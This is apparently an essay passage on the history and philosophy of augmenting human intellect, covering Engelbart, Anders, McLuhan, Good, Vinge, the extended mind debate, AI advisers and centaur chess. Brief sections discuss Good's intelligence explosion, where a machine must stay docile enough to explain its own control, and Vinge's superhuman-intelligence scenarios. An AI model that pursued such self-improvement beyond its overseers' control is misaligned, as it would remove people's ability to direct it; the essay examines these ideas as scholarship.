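Douglas Engelbart believed that how people can handle symbols outside their heads affects their language and their ability to think. He couldn't easily give people a much better pencil to test this, so he and his colleagues made a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick, then compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and typing. He called this "De-Augment" in the list of illustrations to *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). The brick made writing slower and less precise, anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and copying out a passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

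Engelbart then asked how civilisation would have developed if every pencil had been like that. He thought that record-keeping, and the commerce and government that depend on it, would have been very different, and that people would have been less willing to do long calculations or write out careful arguments. This is plausible, and the example helps readers notice a tool they take for granted, but it is weak evidence. The demonstration measured handwriting, not thought, and its subjects had learned to write with ordinary pencils. It also shows only that people lose something when a tool gets worse. They might not gain as much from a tool that was better than a pencil, because at some point the hand no longer limits how fast the writer can work.

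### Tools for making tools

Engelbart (1962) proposed a research programme that would begin by augmenting computer programmers. They often work alone, so an experimenter can study them one at a time. Their material is unambiguous enough for a computer to help with, and their results are easy to judge because a program either works or doesn't. Engelbart was most interested in the fact that the researchers were programmers themselves, so any tool that made programming easier would help them build the next one faster.

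Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. He wanted a group of four to six people whose job was to become better at their job, starting with simple aids for writing and rearranging text and moving on to more advanced ones. They should build rough versions first and leave careful engineering until later, since what they learned might show that some of the early ideas were wrong. He did not think they would need elaborate measurements, because any real improvement in the programmers would be obvious. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, they should take a more scientific approach. He thought such research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

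*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) described a "bootstrap" group at the Stanford Research Institute, which was assigned to develop tools that would make it better at developing such tools. Twelve screens shared one computer, most of them in the researchers' own offices. Users pointed at text with a hand-held device called a mouse while they entered commands on a five-key keypad with the other hand. They could jump between linked passages, reduce a document to its outline and edit it on the screen. The group aimed to keep all of its plans, programs, notes and reports in the system, which was the latest in a series it had developed over five years on three earlier computers.

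So the group did use its tools to improve its tools, but it is harder to say how much faster this made them. Engelbart and English cited experiments in which the mouse was faster and more accurate than a light pen or a joystick. For the system as a whole, they relied mainly on their own experience and on the observation that readers who at first disliked the numbered, outlined text came to prefer it. No unaugmented team did the same work for comparison. The 1962 report gives much larger figures, but these were what Engelbart hoped to find. In an imagined demonstration, a user named Joe says that three augmented people are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without computers.

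A loop that feeds its results back into itself can still level off. If every round of improvement made the team 10 per cent more effective, its effectiveness would double about every seven rounds. But if the easiest improvements came first, and the gains were 50 per cent, then 25, then 12.5, halving each time, the team would improve in every round but never reach two and a half times its original effectiveness. Engelbart gave no reason to expect one pattern rather than the other, and in 1962 nobody had the data to tell which was more likely.

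The team did not make its own computer, so its progress depended partly on what manufacturers could sell it, another example of Ashby's supplementation. A system that suits people who write software may suit diplomats and biologists less well, although Engelbart and English hoped that other fields could use parts of theirs.

The hardest limit to overcome is probably the person. In Engelbart's scheme, every process consists of things people do and things artefacts do, and some human abilities can't be usefully changed. People can learn better methods, but only in small steps, and they still have to read what is on the screen and judge whether it is any good. Licklider's 15 per cent is a crude measure of this limit. As tools improve, the work they can't do takes up a growing share of the time.

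One way past this limit is to let the machine make some of the decisions, which had already begun to happen in Joe's demonstration. When he asks the computer to help him define a new category, it asks him questions, choosing each one based on his earlier answers, and then writes the definition. Joe cheerfully remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat". He started the process and could reject its result, but he also says that the definitions are becoming hard to improve on.

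### What the makers can't imagine

The German philosopher Günther Anders published *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings") in 1956, the same year as Ashby's amplifier. He too believed that people had made a world they could not understand, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. His central idea was a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine, which he named after Prometheus, who steals fire from the gods for humankind in Greek myth. Anders thought the power to act had grown enormously while the feelings that might restrain it had barely grown. His main example was the atomic bomb. Engineers can build a weapon that destroys a city in a moment, but no one can picture the deaths of a hundred thousand people, or feel grief or remorse in proportion.

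He also described a shame that people feel before their own products, because machines are made exactly to a purpose and people are merely born. He thought that people who feel this shame start to treat the machine as the standard and try to change themselves to meet it. He would therefore have seen augmenting people to match machines as a symptom of the problem.

Ashby's amplifier would widen this gap, because it is supposed to find arrangements of society that its users could not have thought of, and its design does not require them to understand the results. Engelbart has a better answer to Anders, since he wanted to increase people's comprehension and not only their output. But comprehension is only part of what Anders thought was missing. A better display could show a bomber's crew exactly how many people lived below them, and they might still be unable to feel what the number meant.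 Anders hoped that people could train their moral imagination to come closer to the scale of their actions. He was not at all sure that they could train it far enough, and he offered little evidence either way beyond his own observations.

In *Understanding Media* (1964), Marshall McLuhan agreed with Ernst Kapp that technologies extend the body and the senses, but he held that every extension is also an amputation. He borrowed the idea from medical research on stress, which held that a body under strain it can't escape protects itself by shutting off the part that hurts. When trade and writing put more demands on people's feet, McLuhan argued, the wheel took over the foot's work, and people became numb to the function they had handed over. In his retelling of the Narcissus story, Narcissus falls in love with a reflection that he fails to recognise as his own. McLuhan thought people are fascinated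 by their technologies in the same way, and that the numbness keeps them from noticing what has happened.

The physiology is best read as a metaphor. The claim that each technology numbs people so thoroughly that they can't notice the numbness is also hard to test, because anyone who reports feeling fine counts as a further case. Experimenters have since been able to study a more modest version, that people lose some of an ability when a machine exercises it for them. Such a loss would matter a good deal to Engelbart's loop, because he assumed that the person stays at least as capable as before while her tools improve. If her judgement weakened as she used it less, she would become less able to assess what the improved tools produced with each round.

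### Leaving the person out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could be improved without people designing them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

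Good's intelligence explosion is Engelbart's regenerative feature with machines in place of the researchers. It escapes the limit that people set on Engelbart's loop, but it can still run into diminishing returns. Good treated the explosion as certain, but his premises show only that each machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them, the series can level off, as it did for the team whose gains halved every round. Good's condition that the machines be docile is just as important, but he discussed it much less. He gave up on people matching machines and hoped that people could still direct them, with the machines explaining how.

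In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought a computer might become superhumanly intelligent by itself, but he also described routes that involved people. Large networks of computers and their users might "wake up" together, biologists might improve the human brain, or the links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman.

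Vinge thought that intelligence amplification deserved more attention than it was getting. It was already happening, often unrecognized, whenever people became better at finding information or communicating. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought that amplification might be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human being and engineers would only have to add to the result. Licklider had treated the partnership of people and computers as a temporary stage before machines took over, but Vinge thought it could be one of the ways superhuman intelligence arrives.

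Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer, and he admitted that he could not. Amplification would at least let people take part in the change. But if only a few people became superhumanly intelligent, they would be a rather frightening elite, and they would keep the competitive habits that humans evolved over millions of years. Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might even turn out kinder than an amplified human one. He also doubted that a person who grew without limit would remain the same person, or feel much sympathy for their former self. People who had not been amplified would then have to hope for that person's goodwill, much as Good's humans had to hope for a docile machine.

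## When a tool counts as part of the mind, 1998 to 2026

Five years after Vinge wrote about ever closer links between people and computers, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that the mind doesn't always stop at the skull, and that even a paper notebook can be part of a person's mind. According to a footnote, the two philosophers listed their names in order of how strongly they believed this, so Andy Clark came before David Chalmers.

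### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can turn a shape in her imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. They cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit, so pressing it does some of the work of thinking.

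Clark and Chalmers also imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They expect readers to agree that the implant's work is part of her thinking. The button does the same work and differs only in being outside her head. Excluding it for that reason would assume the answer, since the dispute is about whether the head is the boundary of the mind. They conclude that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

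The conclusion depends largely on how the reader views the implant. A reader who sees it as a device that passes finished results to the player's mind can apply the same principle in reverse and conclude that neither the implant nor the button does any thinking.

Clark and Chalmers think a resource's place in a person's thinking depends on whether it is reliably there when she needs it. They see some merit in the common objection that real thinking uses only what a person always has with her. But an engineer may carry a slide rule everywhere, and brains also stop working properly during sleep or drunkenness.

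The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this part of the argument, about processes, from a more contentious second part, about beliefs. The second part compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the museum in the notebook he always carries and walks to the same place. The argument then goes as follows:

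1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use.
2. Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her.
3. What makes information a belief is the part it plays in guiding what someone does, and it can play that part from outside the body.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

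Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers think the simplest explanation is that the two men have different beliefs, even though their brains are the same.

Samuel Butler's defender of machines had counted anything at a rich man's disposal as one of his limbs. Clark and Chalmers are stricter. They identify four features that make the notebook such a clear case:

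- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
- The information in it is available without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They were unsure about the fourth condition, since people may acquire beliefs without noticing, but thought the other three crucial. They also thought these features were a matter of degree, and that the weaker they are, the less sense it makes to speak of a belief. Another person can also meet the conditions. For example, a waiter at a woman's favourite restaurant might hold her beliefs about which meals she likes best.

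Clark went further in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), where he argued that people have always been cyborgs, even without implants. On his view, it is human nature to build speech, writing and other props into the way we think. "The Extended Mind" (1998) compares this to a fish that swims efficiently by exploiting swirls in the water, including some it makes with its own tail. In the same way, a child's brain develops among words and learns to rely on them.

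That may well be true of the past, but it doesn't settle whether people can keep pace in the future. Children have years to learn a language, and it stays much the same throughout their lives. But the makers of an AI system may replace it several times while its users are still learning what the first version was good for.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of it

The best-known critics of the thesis are the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who have argued against it since 2001. They accept that Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but deny that being coupled to a mind makes something part of that mind. They call inferring one from the other the "coupling-constitution fallacy". They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil could think that two and two make four because a mathematician was using it.

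Adams and Aizawa also argue that the notebook's ink marks mean "53rd Street" only because people have agreed to read them that way, whereas brain states supposedly have meaning without anyone interpreting them. They add that human memory has patterns the notebook lacks. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

Clark replied that a thinking system might need some parts with meanings of their own, but not every part has to have them. Someone who solves a logic puzzle by picturing overlapping circles is surely thinking, although the meaning of the circles is a convention. The point about lists seems weaker still, since we wouldn't say that a person who remembered the middle and the ends of a list equally well had no memory. As for the pencil, Clark and Chalmers never claimed that coupling was enough to make an object part of the mind. The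 notebook counts because of what it does for Otto, and even then the belief belongs to Otto rather than the notebook.

I think this answers the joke better than it answers the objection. Adams and Aizawa can still ask why a role described so broadly should be the one that matters. Notebooks qualify if the role is just "storing information that guides action", but not if it also includes how memories fade, merge and suggest one another. Clark and Chalmers prefer the broad description because it explains Otto and Inga in the same simple way, but others may care more about the differences.

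A less dramatic position is called embedded cognition. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, its supporters reject the claim that parts of the environment can literally be parts of the mind, but they can still say that thinking depends heavily on notebooks and other aids. Clark and Chalmers insist that the choice between this view and their own is more than a matter of words, because it affects how scientists study thinking. But it doesn't change how quickly Otto finds the museum or how lost he would be without his notebook.

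### What tools extend

Brey's extension thesis avoids this dispute. He argues that tools add to the means people use to carry out their intentions, whether or not the tools are part of anyone's mind. He arrived at this view partly by correcting David Rothenberg, who argued in *Hand's End* (1993) that technology extends human intentions themselves. Brey found it hard to make sense of an intention that extends into the world.

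Brey's view is easier to defend, but it takes people's intentions as given. Rothenberg had noticed that tools also change what people want, by giving them new priorities and making them notice shortcomings that they then build more tools to fix. He also thought that some faculties, including judgement and morality, could not be extended, because a device can extend only what we understand mechanically. An AI adviser challenges that claim, since it offers judgements although nobody has a full mechanical account of how people make theirs. Rothenberg could reply that the adviser replaces its user's judgement instead of extending it.

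Clive Lawson, of the University of Cambridge, holds that technology extends human capabilities, which he distinguishes from the more direct extension of faculties that Ernst Kapp and McLuhan had in mind. For example, someone's capability to phone her sister depends on a working network, a paid bill and her sister answering, as well as on her own voice and hearing, so she can lose it even if nothing happens to her or her telephone. The same is true of AI services, since most of the machinery is in someone else's building.

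In 2010, Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek criticized the idea that technology is an extension of the person. They argued that it treats tools as neutral and people as fully formed, with their goals already set, before they use them. In their view, tools help make people what they are. A telescope, for example, magnifies one patch of sky and hides the rest. They also thought people should ask not only whether a tool is reliable but also how relying on it will change them, and take responsibility for that change.

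In *Defending Extension Theory*, Heersmink (2011) replied that Kiran and Verbeek had lumped together very different theories. In weaker versions, such as Brey's and McLuhan's, tools amplify human abilities but remain separate from the person. In stronger versions, such as Clark's, person and tool can become a single system, so the charge of keeping the two apart is wrong. He added that extension theorists had not thought of tools as neutral. McLuhan worried constantly about what tools do to people, and James Feibleman wrote in 1967 that a tool can help determine the goals people use it for. Heersmink rejected four of Kiran and Verbeek's five arguments but accepted the one about the telescope, admitting that both kinds of theory had neglected how an extension changes what its user perceives.

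Heersmink's defence seems right as a reply to Kiran and Verbeek, but it offers little comfort to someone who hopes to keep pace by extending herself. If Feibleman is correct, a person and her tools may together become very good at pursuing goals she would not have chosen by herself. The point he conceded also matters more for AI than for telescopes, because an astronomer can look up from the eyepiece and see the rest of the sky, while the reader of an AI summary may not know what it left out.

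### From notebooks to agents

Otto's notebook has all four features, at least while he is the only person who writes in it. Clark and Chalmers ask what he would believe if somebody tampered with it, and leave the question open. If a stranger changed "53rd" to "51st", Otto would still consult the notebook, find the entry easily and trust it, but he would never have endorsed the altered entry. We could say that the stranger had given him a false belief or damaged his memory. Either way, Otto is easy to mislead because he habitually trusts the notebook.

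A search engine has a weaker claim to be part of a person's memory than her own saved files. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Anyone with a phone can now meet the condition that the information be readily available. But most search results are new to the user, so she can't have endorsed them before. A careful user doesn't automatically endorse them now either, because the pages may disagree and she has to decide which to believe.

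Chatbot users often skip that decision. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe a change from search engines to "oracles", which gather, weigh and combine the evidence and present one fluent answer. A person who asks a chatbot about everything and believes what she reads meets the conditions of regular use, easy access and automatic endorsement. She doesn't meet the fourth condition, past endorsement, because the chatbot has only just composed the answer.

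Erler and Müller tried a similar test on an imaginary AI adviser that gives moral guidance. They used a later list of Clark's conditions, from 2010, which requires regular use, easy access and more or less automatic endorsement, but not past endorsement. Their user, Theodore, always has the adviser with him and always accepts its advice without hesitation. The adviser meets Clark's conditions, so one could argue that when it reasons about ethics, Theodore is reasoning about ethics too. Erler and Müller point out that this argument fails if the extended mind thesis is false. They put more trust in advisers that prompt people to work out their own views, or whose reasons people consider before deciding whether to follow the advice.

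Even if the thesis is true, it has an odd consequence in Theodore's case. Suppose a friend uses the same adviser but argues with it and rejects a third of its suggestions. She is doing more moral reasoning than he is, yet he has the better claim to have extended his mind. This is probably because Clark and Chalmers designed their conditions for memory. We normally accept our own memories without argument, and life would be difficult if we didn't. But it is usually a fault to accept a moral conclusion without hesitation.

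A chatbot might have a better claim to be part of the mind under the first half of Clark and Chalmers's argument, which concerns processes instead of beliefs. A writer who trades drafts with a chatbot and changes her aims as she reads its suggestions is in the kind of two-way interaction they describe. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the term in its title for writing and drawing with generative AI, and explains it by relating intention to extension. It also considers the risks that such work will be less authentic and that people's creativity will decline.

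Clark is fairly optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a short 2025 article in Nature Communications, he argued that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature, and that we should judge both the threats and the promise of AI with this in mind. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes an interview in which Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I.", provided that the stored information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. By that standard, a program that keeps a person's own notes and plans is much more like Otto's notebook than a general chatbot is.

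Of the four, the agent that gets the landlord's fields planted has the weakest claim to be part of her mind. She gives it one instruction and reads one note at the end. In between, it makes dozens of choices that she doesn't consult, can't easily see and never endorsed. It might still hold a few of her beliefs, as the waiter does, if it keeps a list of the planters she prefers, but that is no reason to call its planning hers.

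Clark's account of extended thinking keeps the living person at the centre, even when the thinking spreads beyond the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this, proposing that a machine could be at the centre, with people as its extensions. An agent that asks the landlord only for a signature, or for the one measurement it can't make itself, would fit this description. Licklider's "humanly extended machines" were an early example.

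### Are opaque systems still extensions?

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, argues that neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots and agents, go beyond the old idea of a tool as an extension of the person. He sorts technology into stages by how it stands between people and the world. The first four stages are sticks and hammers, simple mechanisms such as levers, machines with their own power source, and machines that follow built-in rules. Neural networks are the fifth stage, and a possible sixth would be conscious technology.

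Vacura's crane belongs to the third stage and is far stronger than its operator. But an experienced operator attends to the load at the end of the cable and hardly notices the levers in his hands, so Vacura counts the crane as an extension of the operator's limbs. The operator controls every movement. An industrial robot at the fourth stage works alone, but people have planned each of its movements in advance. People can't plan a neural network's behavior this way, because its makers can't fully predict what it will do or reconstruct why it did it. Vacura compares such systems to dogs, which people breed and train for human purposes but which remain partly independent. He makes an exception for assistance systems that anticipate what a user is trying to do and correct her actions to fit.

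Opacity seems the weakest of Vacura's reasons. Inga doesn't know how her brain finds the museum's address, and nobody concludes that her memory isn't hers. He also overstates his case by calling the systems "fully unpredictable" in his conclusion, since people predict them well enough to use them all day. Autonomy is a better reason, but Feng and colleagues showed that a developer can give the same model a lot of autonomy or very little. A neural network that finishes a typist's sentence might belong with Vacura's exceptions, while the same network carrying out tasks overnight is more like the dog. So it would be better to ask how someone uses a system than which stage its technology belongs to.

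Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* defends the opposite view, that AI is "a genuine extension of human intelligence". It argues that language already contains structures of human understanding, which AI systems learn to model and continue, and that the people who build and use AI therefore remain responsible for it. This may be a fair account of where a chatbot's abilities come from, but it concerns humanity in general, not any particular user. Training the landlord's agent on other people's books doesn't give her control over it. The conclusion about responsibility is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on AI being an extension of people, since a dog's owner is responsible for the dog even though it isn't part of her.

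### If the AI is part of me, have I kept pace?

If the extended mind thesis is true, and the landlord and her AI adviser now form one mind, then every new release of the adviser improves her mind. She therefore keeps pace with the technology by definition, even if she does nothing herself.

As a crude illustration, suppose the landlord and the adviser each contribute 10 points to a total of 20. If the adviser's contribution grows to 990, the total becomes 1,000 and the landlord's share falls from a half to one per cent, even though she still contributes 10 points.

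Redrawing the boundary therefore moves the gap inside the person without closing it. If the adviser counts as part of the landlord, we still have to ask whether the rest of her can understand and direct it. People can already have parts they can't direct, such as a compulsion to wash their hands.

It is also unclear who sets the goals. Gutoreva and colleagues want AI to count as part of the self, with the human half setting the goals. But they also discuss a proposal that AI acts as a "System 0", which filters what people notice before they start to think consciously. If that is right, the landlord may choose freely among the crops her adviser mentions and never consider the ones it leaves out. They admit that nobody has directly tested the System 0 proposal, though any ranked list of suggestions has some such effect. Calling the adviser's suggestions her own would only make the effect harder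 to notice.

Checking a tool's results is even harder to reconcile with counting the tool as part of the mind, because one condition for counting is that the user endorses those results automatically. The more completely a tool meets that condition, the less its user checks it. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that people who treat a chatbot as an oracle may keep the illusion of understanding while losing the ability to audit what it tells them. Trusting it about the right amount overall isn't enough either. Suppose the adviser's judgment is better than the landlord's on 70 of her 100 fields, and she follows it on 70 chosen at random. On average, she will follow it on 21 fields where her own judgment was better and overrule it on 21 where its judgment was better, so she will make the wrong choice on 42 of the 100.

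Their remedy, which they call co-regulation, is for people and AI to keep each other in check. They want AI systems to justify their answers, show how uncertain they are and draw on a range of sources. They also think co-regulation should replace the usual approach to AI safety, which treats the AI as a separate agent to be constrained. The practical advice is sensible, but it fits badly with the theory. Otto doesn't ask his notebook for reasons, and a user who asks her AI for them is treating it as separate from herself. Gutoreva and colleagues also acknowledge that they developed the proposal mainly with chatbots in mind and that it may not hold for agents that work over long periods, which are the systems people would probably find hardest to check.

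Clark and Chalmers say that a person's competence will drop when she loses the tool, just as it would if she lost part of her brain. They take this as a sign that the tool was part of her thinking, so the loss can't count against their thesis. Experiments are needed to find out how large the loss is and whether her own skills shrank while she used the tool. Somebody who wants to keep power over her future will also care who can take the tool away. Inga's memory is fairly safe from other people, but a company can change its chatbot overnight or stop offering it. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, asks whether we should see technology, including AI, as a strategy of humanity towards nature or of some people over others. If we speak only of extending "the human", we may overlook the second possibility.

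One consequence of the thesis could help the user. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, taking Otto's notebook is closer to injuring him than to stealing from him. That would give him a very strong complaint, but it wouldn't restore the directions to the museum that he lost with the notebook.

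## What people add to human-machine teams, 1998 to 2026

A human-machine team is a person and a machine working on one task. Whether or not an AI system is part of its user's mind, an experimenter can test what the user adds to their joint work by removing her and seeing whether the results get worse. Chess suits this test unusually well because every game has a score and because people have competed in partnership with chess programs, known as engines, since 1998.

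### Amateurs, grandmasters and engines

In 1985 the Russian grandmaster Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all, as he recalled in The New York Review of Books in 2010. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, and the following year he tried playing with a computer instead of against one. Computers seemed strong where people were weak, and vice versa, so he hoped the two together would play the best chess anyone had seen.

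Kasparov called the new format "Advanced Chess" and tried it in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer running the chess software of his choice and could consult a database of a few million games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, since neither player had to worry about blunders.

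Six games are too few to prove this explanation, but it is plausible. On this explanation, the main benefit of the computers was to narrow the gap between the two players, which has little to do with keeping pace with machines. Neither man played against a computer working alone, so the match could not show whether he added anything to his own computer's play.

A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, entered, but according to Kasparov it was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that Hydra failed to get through the main event, and that another machine playing without human help got through but was then completely outclassed by a grandmaster with a lesser machine.

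Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. Their American chess ratings were 1,685 and 1,381, low enough that a grandmaster would expect to beat either of them nearly every time. They used three ordinary computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explained that they usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, taken from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. They each explored different lines of play, and when either found a promising one, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations of it.

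Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse one. That is a fair summary, but "weak" describes only how well the pair played without computers. They knew the engines well, including how each judged particular kinds of position, and had prepared their openings thoroughly. In the decisive game, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of online engine games and a key move from a correspondence game played a few months earlier. Later, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen instead to hinder Dobrov's only sensible plan.

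Chess engines were already stronger than any unaided person by this time. Kasparov says matches between people and machines were interesting from about 1994 to 2004, after which the machines were too strong. So a person can be worse than a machine at a whole task and still improve the machine's results. She needs to know something the machine doesn't or make different mistakes, and she needs to recognise when to overrule it.

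Two years later, the advantage had become less clear. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth freestyle tournament. But *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that the same machine came only sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master.

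Tournament results depend partly on luck and partly on hardware, so *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* looks at the moves themselves. It compares 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by computers playing alone in those years, using Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, to evaluate the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when the study ranked performances by the average size of their mistakes.

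A team might match the best move more often and still have a higher average error if its occasional mistakes were larger. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the teams, because the computers with the lowest average error had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. I think the study is good evidence that people added something, but it doesn't show that teams were better in every respect.

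### Choosing between engines

In "centaur" chess, a human and one or more programs play as a team. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the human partner usually decided which program to follow when programs gave conflicting advice, rather than adding their own chess judgement. As engines improved, choosing between them stopped being worthwhile. It became useful again once there were strong engines that worked on quite different principles, but another program now does the choosing.

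Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied this kind of choice by simulating a chess team. The team paired Maia, a program trained to play as people do, with Leela, a much stronger engine that had learned by playing against itself. A third component chose whose move to play. Shoresh found a high potential for the pair to do better than either member alone, which supports centaur players' claim that they could find their own relative advantages over a superhuman program. But he then trained a network to recognise those advantages without giving it any chess expertise, and it did this better than an expert.

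This result suggests that human-like judgement can improve a superhuman engine, at least in principle. But a program supplied that judgement and decided when to use it, so the result supports including people less than it might seem to. A team can benefit from members with different strengths even if none of them is a person.

### When every game is a draw

Correspondence chess gives people their best chance to contribute, because players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Edwards (2023) wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* just after winning the 32nd world correspondence championship.

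Edwards used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, he reached a position from a well-known book, which recommended castling. Engines of the time also preferred castling because it left White a pawn ahead, but it led to a certain draw, since Black could set up a blockade that the extra pawn couldn't break. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to an ending White could win. The engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to detect the difference, a limitation known as the horizon effect. Edwards could see it without calculating every move because he understood which kinds of ending are drawn.

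Newer engines use neural networks to judge positions, and Edwards thought that they had changed everything within about two years. In the championship final he tried to beat Sergey Osipov with a four-step plan to force one of Black's pawns down the board. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn as far as he wanted at that stage. Continuing would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. His plan may well have extended further ahead than the engines could calculate, as he says, but it didn't win. He won only two games in the final, one of them because of his opponent's clerical error.

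Results since then have been more extreme. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) put the share of draws in top correspondence events at 80 to 90 per cent. The 33rd world championship final, which lasted almost three years, produced 126 draws and ten wins, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, and the ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. In his next annual report, which has the same title, Tani (2026) wrote that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

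These draws show that no finalist's skill gave him a winning advantage over another finalist with similar engines, but they don't quite show that the finalists added nothing. Chess may be a draw when both sides play perfectly, in which case two excellent teams will usually draw even if each is a little better than its engine. A draw also doesn't show whether a player spent weeks on research or copied the engine's first suggestion.

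Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, disagreed about how to read this evidence. One thought the players must be adding something, because otherwise they would let the computer play alone. Another replied that people may keep playing for many reasons. Entries for the championship's preliminary stage seem to support the reply, since they rose from 180 players in 2025 to 221 in 2026 although almost nobody could win a game in the final. The more useful suggestion was to test the question directly, for example by having Edwards and his usual equipment play an ordinary engine operated by a novice. Giving both sides the same computing power and time would make the test fairer.

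Such a test would measure what *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of research on chess, calls synergy. The review follows Vaccaro and colleagues in separating synergy from augmentation:

- Augmentation occurs when a person does better with the machine than without it.
- Synergy requires more, namely that the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone.

Anyone who plays a modern engine's moves has greatly augmented her chess, but she has no synergy with the engine unless some of her changes to its moves are improvements. The review describes a moving boundary between tasks where people still improve the result and tasks where the machine does at least as well alone. As the engine gets better, its partner has fewer mistakes to correct but just as many chances to spoil a good move.

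Some people can gain from chess engines even after they have stopped adding anything to the engines' play. Kasparov noted that Bobby Fischer's record as the youngest grandmaster, set in 1958, stood until 1991, and that players had broken it twenty times between then and 2010. He attributed this partly to databases and to strong programs that young players could practise against at home. These players improved, but that did not narrow the gap with the machines.

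Edwards calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to find their professions under stress within a decade. Chess may not be a very good guide to those jobs. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a human partner has no special knowledge of the team's goal. An engine can also play millions of games against itself and learn from the results. A lawyer's client may not know what she wants from a divorce until somebody explains her options, and nobody can repeat the divorce a million times to learn what works. But the human contribution isn't necessarily safe in every occupation where the goal is unclear, because a client might prefer to work out what she wants by talking to an AI.

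### Human, cyborg and AI periods

*Cyborg Periods*, an essay written in 2023 at the ACS research group, generalises the history of chess. It argues that there won't be a single moment when AI overtakes people. Each field of activity may instead pass through up to three periods:

- In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may start to help a little.
- In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so teams outperform both unaided people and AI alone.
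- In the AI period, AI does about as well alone as it does in a team, and the human contribution is somewhere between negligible and harmful.

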